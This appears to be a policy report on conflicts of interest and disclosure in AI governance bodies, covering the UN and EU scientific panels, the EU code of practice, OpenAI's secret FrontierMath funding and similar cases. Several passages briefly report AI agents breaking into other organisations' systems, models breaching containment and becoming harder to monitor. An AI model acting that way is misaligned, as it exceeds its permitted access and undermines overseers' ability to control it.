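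Members must disclose these interests, but the panel's first report contained no declarations from individual members, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observed in July in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. The resolution calls for donations to be public, but not members' declarations. The critics compared the panel's practice with that of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

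Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the outlet that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. They propose publishing every member's declaration and setting up a conflict-of-interest committee, with rules for when a member must step back from a topic. This seems right, and publishing the declarations would take little work because members have already filled them in.

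The panel's founders left much of this undecided. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

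In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A link to a company's financier is looser than a job at the company, but without published declarations of interest, outsiders have trouble telling how serious such a link is.

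### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued its preliminary report in July 2026, four months after its members first met. The report warned that safeguards were falling behind capabilities and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The members affirmed a "broad consensus" and did not have to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues thought this smoothed over disagreements that the panel was supposed to document. It also makes the effect of company ties harder to judge, because nobody outside the panel would know if the members from Google DeepMind and Meta had objected to a finding about labs or persuaded the others to soften it.

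Tucker and colleagues also found that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One of their examples is an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That figure appears to come from METR, which is not a developer but depends on labs for access. The panel could hardly have avoided such sources, since few others measure frontier models, but it could have said more about how it allowed for the sources' interests.

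The panel is better protected on one point than critics feared. They wondered whether governments would filter its reports, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. UN officials have since stated in a press release that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). UN staff still run the secretariat and give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it.

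That press release announced the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the attack on Hugging Face. The panel published it as an unedited advance version on 21 September, about two months after the attack. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. Readers can look up the same material, which is a strength. But the panel could publish so quickly only because the companies had disclosed a good deal and had let an evaluator investigate. It has no power to demand documents from a lab that does not want to share them.

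Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected that the brief treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical fault in its models. The brief did attribute the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access, but its emphasis still affects whom governments hold responsible. Members employed by Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, might want OpenAI to look careless, or might prefer an explanation that spares the whole industry. A recusal rule would remove the need to guess which motive applied. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

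### Whether lab researchers should have seats

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, recommended a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Companies would have their own advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. The EU went further with its own scientific panel, whose rules exclude anyone with a job or contract at an AI provider that could affect their independence (EU, *Scientific panel of independent experts*, 2025).

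There are reasons to exclude lab staff besides the salaries and shares they have at stake. A member from a lab sees drafts before her employer's critics do, and she may find it hard to set aside what she has read when colleagues ask how regulators are thinking. Her presence also gives governments that dislike a finding an easy reason to dismiss it. Her NDA still applies while she is on the panel, so she can't share the unpublished facts that the panel most lacks.

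The General Assembly accepted the opposite view in practice when it appointed employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. United Nations University (2025), the UN's research arm, wanted scientific panels to draw on "private sector insights" in ways that preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest, but it did not go as far as arguing for industry seats. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* warned that even the limit of two members per nationality or institution might exclude world-class experts. That worry has some force in AI, because a few companies in two countries train almost all the leading models and employ many of the people who know how to train them.

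Those people can legally offer their judgement. Someone who has trained a frontier model can tell which published benchmarks are easy to game, which safety measures engineers quietly switch off, and which gaps in a company's report are suspicious, often from public documents alone. A panel probably does not need to give her a vote to get this judgement. The International AI Safety Report obtained comments from four frontier labs without making any of their employees authors, and Oxford's working groups would have allowed longer discussions on similar terms. These arrangements seem better than full membership for a panel that has to assess the labs, provided it publishes the companies' comments and its replies, as the IPCC does with comments on its drafts.

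Supporters of exclusion tend to overlook that it depends on ties being easy to see. Many academics who study frontier models have had grants, consulting fees or model access from the companies that make them. The panel's website lists Barral's employer beside her name, but it probably would not list a professor's consulting contract with the same company.

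## The EU code of practice and its scientific panel

The European Commission let AI labs help shape the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, in a consultation that ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and involved about 1,000 participants. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel to help it enforce the act. It gave the members stricter rules on interests than the UN gave its own panel. For example, a professor who had consulted for a lab within the past five years would have to declare it publicly before joining.

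### The plenary, the chairs and the written comments

The code is for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show officials that it complies with the law. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen outside experts wrote the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these experts led four working groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of serious risks, technical safeguards, and companies' own risk management.

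All the participants belonged to a plenary, which first met online on 30 September 2024. They included model developers, firms that build products on those models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. They could comment on each draft at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, while the rest answered online polls, typed questions into a form or filled in a questionnaire.

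The European Commission counted 354 written submissions to the chairs on the first draft alone. The chairs presented summaries of the group discussions to the plenary, but the drafts don't attribute changes to particular comments. The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits hundreds of participants collectively. Someone whose advice the chairs had rejected would have had trouble finding out why.

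The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had answered an open call. The criteria were expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", so anyone who owned shares in a lab should not have qualified. The labs could still argue their case to the chairs and had more opportunities to do so than anyone else.

### Separate workshops for the labs

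Model developers attended the plenary with the other participants, but the chairs also met them in dedicated workshops. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft to discuss, and the AI Office scheduled a fourth round for late March 2025.

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a report on technology companies' influence over the code of practice, based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), the groups concluded that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI.

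The Commission had published its reasons for the workshops before the report came out. It described the developers as the code's main addressees and promised to share minutes with everyone in the plenary. Such meetings are defensible, because a voluntary code achieves little if no lab signs it, and the chairs needed to know which tests and safeguards were feasible. Sharing minutes deals fairly well with the charge of secrecy, but not with the charge of unequal access, because a campaigner who reads them can't reply to a lab's argument while the chairs are listening to it. The Commission also couldn't easily argue that labs needed privacy to discuss trade secrets, since their competitors were in the same workshops.

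The last months of drafting are harder to defend. After the third draft, in March 2025, drafting paused for another round of consultation with the labs, and the final code appeared on 10 July. According to the European Commission, the chairs had also planned to invite civil society groups and smaller firms to further talks. But at the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies. Participants without that access had no fourth draft to comment on.

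The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their claim that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said that they had raised this with the Commission and that it had failed to respond. If the groups were right about these conflicts, the Commission was stricter about the chairs' interests than about the consultancies'.

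### A stronger rule on outside testing

The chairs considerably changed the rule on independent testing. Under the first draft, a company would have had outside experts test its riskiest models before release "as necessary", which left much to the company's judgement. The final code normally requires outside evaluation of these models. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

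The drafts don't record who asked for the stronger rule or for the exceptions, but other sources reveal some of the pressure on the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that the code could create "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". People who thought the code too strict probably didn't ask for more outside testing, though they may have welcomed the exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the finished code. Meta refused, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted from its access to the chairs.

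Companies that sign must give the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. They need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. Officials therefore learn far more than the participants who commented on the drafts.

### What officials can demand, and Article 78

The AI Act also lets the Commission demand information that a company would prefer to keep private. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, to evaluate the models itself. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers, as its evaluation unit has a staff of 36,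 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Commission first used this power, which the UN panel lacks, in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

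The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers dispute whether this puts the labs' tests beyond the AI Office's authority. If it does, officials could ask freely about released models but might have trouble getting test results for unreleased ones, which are among the facts outsiders most lack.

Article 78 of the act binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act, including members of the scientific panel. They must protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and source code. They may request only information that is strictly necessary, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

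The article allows some disclosure. It doesn't prevent authorities from sharing information with each other or issuing warnings, and it refers to exceptions in EU trade secret law, such as the one for revealing misconduct in the public interest. Anyone may also request a document from the Commission under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An official who learns that a lab's safeguard doesn't work can press the lab to repair it without revealing the flaw to attackers, but if the official accepts a poor repair, outsiders may never find out.

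### Choosing the scientific panel

The panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which apply many EU rules. Only two of the current members are American, though most frontier labs are in the United States.

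The regulation bars panel members from jobs and contracts with AI providers only where these could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omitted that condition and started the ban on the day a candidate applied.

Candidates also had to fill in a long declaration of interests. It covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and research funding over the previous five years, including funding that went to the candidate's institution. It also covers expert testimony given on behalf of others, patents, the interests of spouses, parents and children, and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work. If a candidate declares an interest, the Commission can appoint them without conditions, reject them, or appoint them but keep them out of particular meetings,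 drafting work and votes. Critics want this kind of recusal rule for the UN panel.

The Commission publishes the members' declarations but takes technical steps to keep them out of search engine results, so readers may have to look for them on the Commission's website. This protects the privacy of relatives named in the declarations, but somewhat limits the public scrutiny that publication is meant to allow.

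The rules still allow people with close knowledge of labs to join. The European Commission's list of members includes Jacob Hilton and Miles Brundage, who both used to work at OpenAI. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, and Charlotte Stix, who has also worked there. The ban covers an expert's own job and contracts, so it apparently doesn't exclude someone whose employer tests models under a contract with a lab. A stricter rule would have excluded some of the few people outside labs who have tested frontier models before release.

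*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), is more pessimistic. It argues that AI companies have spent so much on think tanks and universities that the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It also warns that companies could overturn enforcement decisions in court if the panel is not impartial. The declaration form partly addresses the first concern because it covers money paid to a candidate's institution. It is less likely to reveal a grant from a foundation whose wealth comes from a lab's shares.

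Some panel members have another kind of tie, which a financial disclosure form would not show. Four of them, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, were among the thirteen people who wrote the code. They know what its wording was meant to achieve, but may be slow to see its faults. The panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel through Bengio.

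### Access to secrets and the qualified alert

Panel members must keep what they learn through their panel work confidential, and they sign a declaration promising to do so. Most of them will see few company secrets. If the panel needs a lab's documents for a task, the member in charge of the task (the rapporteur) must get the support of at least a third of the members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the lab.

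Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task (normally two) may read what the lab sends, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first describe how they will keep it safe. The panel's other 57 members must rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

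The panel's strongest power is the **qualified alert**, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that one meets the conditions for the act's strictest rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Members can start preparing one without being asked, but a majority (at least 31 of the 60) must vote for it.

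The AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert from the panel, though the period doesn't start until it has all the information it wants. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the company to take action, or close the alert. The regulation doesn't oblige the AI Office to act. It also doesn't explicitly require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could warn of a danger and the AI Office could dismiss the warning without the public knowing.

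The panel had probably not issued any alerts by late November 2026, since the Commission's accounts of its work mention none. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Officials asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel had already discussed that subject, so it may have suggested the question.

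The members first met in person on 23 November, when they were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as evaluations, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is too early to judge whether their advice changes what officials do, but the questions to the two labs show that the members can influence what officials find out.

### Comments to American agencies

An American request for comment works more like the first stage of the EU code than like the panel. An agency publishes a proposal or a list of questions, anyone may respond, and the agency normally posts the responses online. In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI action plan, and METR responded that March. The White House told respondents to include a statement that their submissions contained no confidential or business-proprietary information. The government later published more than 10,000 responses.

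Some agencies accept confidential information. The Commerce Department often asks companies to mark the confidential parts, explain why they should stay private, and supply a second version for publication. If someone later requests the full text under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information under the law's fourth exemption. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Marking information as confidential helps, but the agency and sometimes a court must still decide whether the claim is justified.

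Confidential submissions give an agency better evidence, but other commenters can't see them to correct mistakes. A lab could tell officials privately that a proposed test would cost $50 million, and an evaluator who runs the same test for far less would have no chance to reply. Public summaries of confidential comments would reduce this problem if they included the main claims and left out the technical details.

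### What a researcher under an NDA can contribute

Suppose a researcher knows that her lab gave outside evaluators only four days with a new model, and that the lab hasn't published this. She has signed an NDA but no non-disparagement clause. In a comment on the EU code or to an American agency, she could cite published complaints about short evaluations, explain from general experience why four days is too little, and propose that labs disclose how long evaluators had, but she could not reveal what happened at her lab. If she still works there, she may also need the lab's permission to comment.

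Marking her comment as confidential would not change this. The Freedom of Information Act exemption can keep a secret from the public, but it doesn't allow her to give her employer's secret to the government. The lab could submit the fact itself or authorise her to do so. If it refused, she would need a whistleblower law or the trade secret immunity, and both are badly suited to consultations. The immunity, for example, doesn't cover advice on what a future rule should require. An employee with evidence that her lab has broken the AI Act should use the AI Office's whistleblower tool instead of a comment form.

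She couldn't join the scientific panel while she worked for the lab. She could apply after leaving, but the panel's confidentiality rules would not release her from her old NDA. She could still suggest questions for officials to put to labs. For example, officials could ask every developer to list its outside evaluations and their length. Suggesting this would not reveal the secret, provided she could justify the request from public sources, but asking about "the four-day evaluation in March" would. Many NDAs forbid using confidential information as well as disclosing it, so she would also need to check hers.

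If the Commission sent that question, the lab would have to supply the fact. The researcher's former colleagues could help write the answer without breaching their own NDAs, because their employer would have authorised them. If she was the rapporteur or a contributor, she could then read the answer and use it in the panel's advice to the AI Office.

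## Undisclosed funding and held-back research: FrontierMath and OpenAI's economists

On its declaration form, the European Commission asks experts who has funded their research, but they may not be free to answer. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with OpenAI's money. In 2024, Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without the company's permission.

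### How OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came out

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, for an advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. Contributors signed NDAs, and Epoch told them not to discuss problems by email or work on them in shared online editors. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors probably believed that only Epoch would hold the answers and run the tests.

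The early versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December Epoch added a sentence thanking the company for its support, and about seven hours later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* points out that the funding became public only when the record did. Epoch had asked for permission to name its sponsor before the November launch, but received it only just before the o3 announcement. For six weeks, people discussed FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would rank, had paid for it.

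The new sentence in the paper still didn't reveal what OpenAI could see. After the LessWrong post drew attention to this, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, in January 2025, that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. OpenAI would receive only the problems in that set, so that Epoch could check the company's results independently. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch.

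The holdout set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post, wrote as if the set already existed. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer personally thought the score was genuine.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI invented its figure, because the company had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with much more computing power per problem, and on a somewhat different set of problems. But in December 2024 readers had only OpenAI's higher score, and OpenAI had the answers to the problems. Newer models have long since passed both scores.

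Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train models on the problems. Several people urged Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and labs sometimes train on data without noticing.

A lab can also benefit from a test without training on it. If it scores dozens of small experimental models on the problems, it learns which design changes improve mathematical ability and can use them in its next large model. A company that receives only one score for each finished model learns much less. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. That is plausible, because OpenAI had probably had the problems for only a few months. The worry applies more to later models.

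### Epoch's apology and its new practice

Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder and treated openness with the mathematicians as a non-negotiable part of the agreement. He also said the contract "specifically prevented us" from disclosing who had paid and what OpenAI could see.

Epoch AI later described the restriction more narrowly. It said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, though not which one, and that it had told some of them but not others. The two accounts can both be true, but the second is worse for Epoch, because it means that Epoch left many mathematicians uninformed when the contract didn't require it to. Had they known, some would probably have refused to take part, and others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI.

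Epoch AI promised to let future contributors see who was paying and who would get the data before they started work, and to publish the same information. Epoch now lists donations of $70,000 or more, with entries up to October 2026. One is a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath. The promise to publish sponsorship and data agreements is the more important change, because OpenAI was a customer and not a donor, so a list of donations alone would not reveal another deal like the first one.

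### Why a hidden tie is worse than a declared one

If readers had known in November 2024 that OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, they could have treated an OpenAI score as a company's test of its own product. They had no reason to, because the contract, like OpenAI's exit agreements, kept the existence of the tie secret.

A contract of this kind also harms organisations that have no undisclosed sponsors. Once readers learn that an evaluator can be barred from naming a sponsor, they can no longer take the lack of a declared sponsor as a sign of independence.

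One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested regularly asking organisations whether they had undisclosed funders and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An organisation bound by a secrecy clause would answer "can't reply", which would at least alert readers to the clause. The method works only if organisations without such clauses always answer "no", since otherwise "can't reply" might not indicate a clause. A sponsor could also forbid its partner to take part. It would be simpler for evaluators to refuse any contract that hides the sponsor's name, though a small group that needs the money may find that hard.

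People who followed the dispute disagreed about what was wrong. Some thought the funding was minor but OpenAI's access to the answers was serious. One objected only to the concealment. A declared sale of the problems to OpenAI would have been easy to defend, because good benchmarks are expensive and Epoch had approached several potential funders before it made a deal with OpenAI. A rough outside estimate put the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million.

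### Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Readers saw the FrontierMath result without knowing who had paid for the test, but when a lab holds back its own research, they may never learn that there was a result. Miles Brundage, now a member of the EU's scientific panel, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because of its limits on publishing. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently advising its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

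In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he could not publish on every subject he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about his employer but was sure he had sometimes failed, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he felt he had already given executives and the board most of the advice he had for them.

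Brundage still recommended that most people who could work at OpenAI do so, and he didn't accuse it of suppressing any particular paper. His account is good evidence that publication review can lead a senior researcher to leave, but we can learn little from it about what the public missed.

Brundage conceded that he would lose some inside information by leaving. He expected the loss to be small because he thought the models inside the labs were not far ahead of the ones on sale. The loss is probably larger now, because labs have since kept some of their most capable models in-house for weeks or months. Brundage also expected leaving to make him more credible, since people often dismiss warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when they come from a company that sells AI.

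Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he led. The company's economists, who had recently been part of that team, moved to a new group under Aaron Chatterji, its first chief economist.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, such as evidence that AI was costing people their jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises Wired's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, had left in September. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in the months before the report.

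Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a message to staff that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as point out problems. OpenAI told Wired that its economists did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company but awkward for a research team. A government can use a study that finds job losses even if OpenAI has no remedy to announce with it, and waiting for one could delay the study for a long time. Another reason for doubt was that Chatterji, according to Gizmodo, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job is to win over governments and the public. An economist in that department may soften a finding without anyone telling her to.

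Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because only people inside OpenAI can tell whether the unpublished work contains sound results that embarrassed the company or weak ones that any careful editor would have rejected.

OpenAI has continued to publish on jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by how AI might affect them. Morningstar reported that the study put 18% of jobs at relatively higher risk of being eliminated in the near term. That would be nearly 27 million jobs, so OpenAI doesn't publish only comforting numbers. But Morningstar presented the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts, and OpenAI filed it under "Global Affairs" on its website. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found shifting demand for freelancers and larger budgets for projects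 that involve AI, which are findings that benefit both companies if customers believe them.

These studies may all be accurate and still mislead as a group. Suppose a team completes ten studies, five of which find that AI harms workers, and the company publishes the five hopeful ones and only one of the others. A reader would conclude that one study in six found harm, when half did. Checking the six published papers would not reveal the mistake. Medicine partly solves this problem by registering clinical trials publicly before anyone knows the results, so that a missing result is at least visible. A lab could do the same for its economic research without revealing trade secrets.

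OpenAI also began a programme in 2026 to support outside economists who study AI's effects. This could help considerably if the economists are free to publish without the company's approval. OpenAI still chooses which proposals to support, partly by how well they fit the programme's priorities.

### Ian Hogarth and the government taskforce

An adviser with a financial tie has four main remedies: disclosing it, stepping back from the decisions it affects (recusal), selling the asset (divestment), or staying out of the role (exclusion). Ian Hogarth used the first three when he became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce had £100 million, and AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute.

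Hogarth, a technology investor, held shares in several companies that the taskforce would deal with. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, names Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller AI safety and security firms, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had not required it. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI.

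The sales used June 2023 prices, regardless of the shares' value when the deals closed. This rule was sensible because private shares can take months to sell, and Hogarth was making decisions about the industry in the meantime. It also meant he gave up any later rise in value, which in Anthropic's case was probably a lot of money.

He remained a partner at Plural, the investment firm he had co-founded. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope, or in government purchasing from companies in which he had an interest. He also promised not to share non-public information from his government work with his outside interests, though outsiders had no way to check whether he kept that promise. It mattered more for him than for most advisers because an investor could profit from knowing how a lab's unreleased model performed.

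His critics in Parliament objected mainly to the secrecy of these arrangements. The UK government's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, mentioned divestments but named no companies. A House of Lords committee asked for more detail. Munby (2023), the department's most senior official, replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and she would not publish it. In its February report, House of Lords (2024), the committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy and praised him for accepting a financial loss. But it complained that the public knew too little about the measures and that the government had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete. The committee wanted a public statement within six months of any such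 appointment.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published its register of his interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started. He had apparently done most of what a critic could ask of him, but for much of that time the public had to take this on trust.

Selling shares also doesn't change someone's beliefs or contacts. The same committee worried about "groupthink", and had heard complaints that people who built powerful models were drawing the government's attention to catastrophic risks and away from matters such as copyright and bias. An investor who has spent years among AI founders may still share their view of which risks matter after selling. The committee wanted officials and outside critics to challenge policies systematically, which seems more useful here than another rule about money.

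### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. This California AI safety bill, which came a year before SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo audits. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, publicly launched tools for testing the safety of AI models. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024) accused him of a possible conflict of interest, because the tools seemed well suited to producing the kind of evidence the audits would need.

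Gray Swan (2024) responded within a week. It denied that it was or would become an auditing company and said it took no position on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

Gray Swan's denial was only a partial answer, because a law that makes AI developers spend more on safety could raise demand for security products even if the company selling them never conducts an audit. Hendrycks largely removed this possible motive by giving up his shares. But he did so after his organisation had helped to draft the bill, so divesting couldn't undo any influence his stake had already had. Anyone who suspected such influence would have had to look for signs of it in the bill itself.

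He also kept advising both Gray Swan and Elon Musk's lab xAI. The bill would probably have covered xAI, though he told Time that he held no equity in it and took a salary of $1 a year. A critic could still argue that he wanted both companies to do well, or that his role at xAI gave him influence he would not want to lose. Fortune (2024) noted that the criticism over Gray Swan was part of a fierce campaign against the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Opponents of a law have good reason to look for conflicts of interest among its supporters, and the conflicts they find may still be real. They are likely to use an adviser's shareholding against the policy, whatever his motives.

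### Where recusal and exclusion fall short

Recusal suits an adviser whose tie affects a small part of the work. A member of a large panel who has consulted for one lab can leave the room when the panel discusses that lab. Recusal is harder for the chair of a body that deals with all the labs. Hogarth could stay out of a purchasing decision, but he had to help decide which risks the taskforce would study, and that choice affected every company in the industry.

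A British case in 2026 showed how fragile recusal can be. Matt Clifford was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. In its letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, a House of Commons committee described the job as a global lobbying role and noted that the government had reportedly first decided to let him keep both posts. ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled the agency's dealings with the company and that Clifford neither took part in them nor saw them. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he stepped down on 7 September, after an MP had objected. The separation may have worked as Anthropic described,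 but people outside ARIA couldn't check, and it covered contracts rather than the chair's general influence over the agency.

Excluding people with conflicts of interest avoids these difficulties but loses their expertise. The Lords committee thought some conflicts were inevitable if governments wanted people from industry. A rule barring anyone who had ever invested in a lab would have excluded Hogarth before he could sell his holdings. A ban on current employees, like the EU panel's, is easier to justify because people can comply by resigning, as Brundage had already done for his own reasons.

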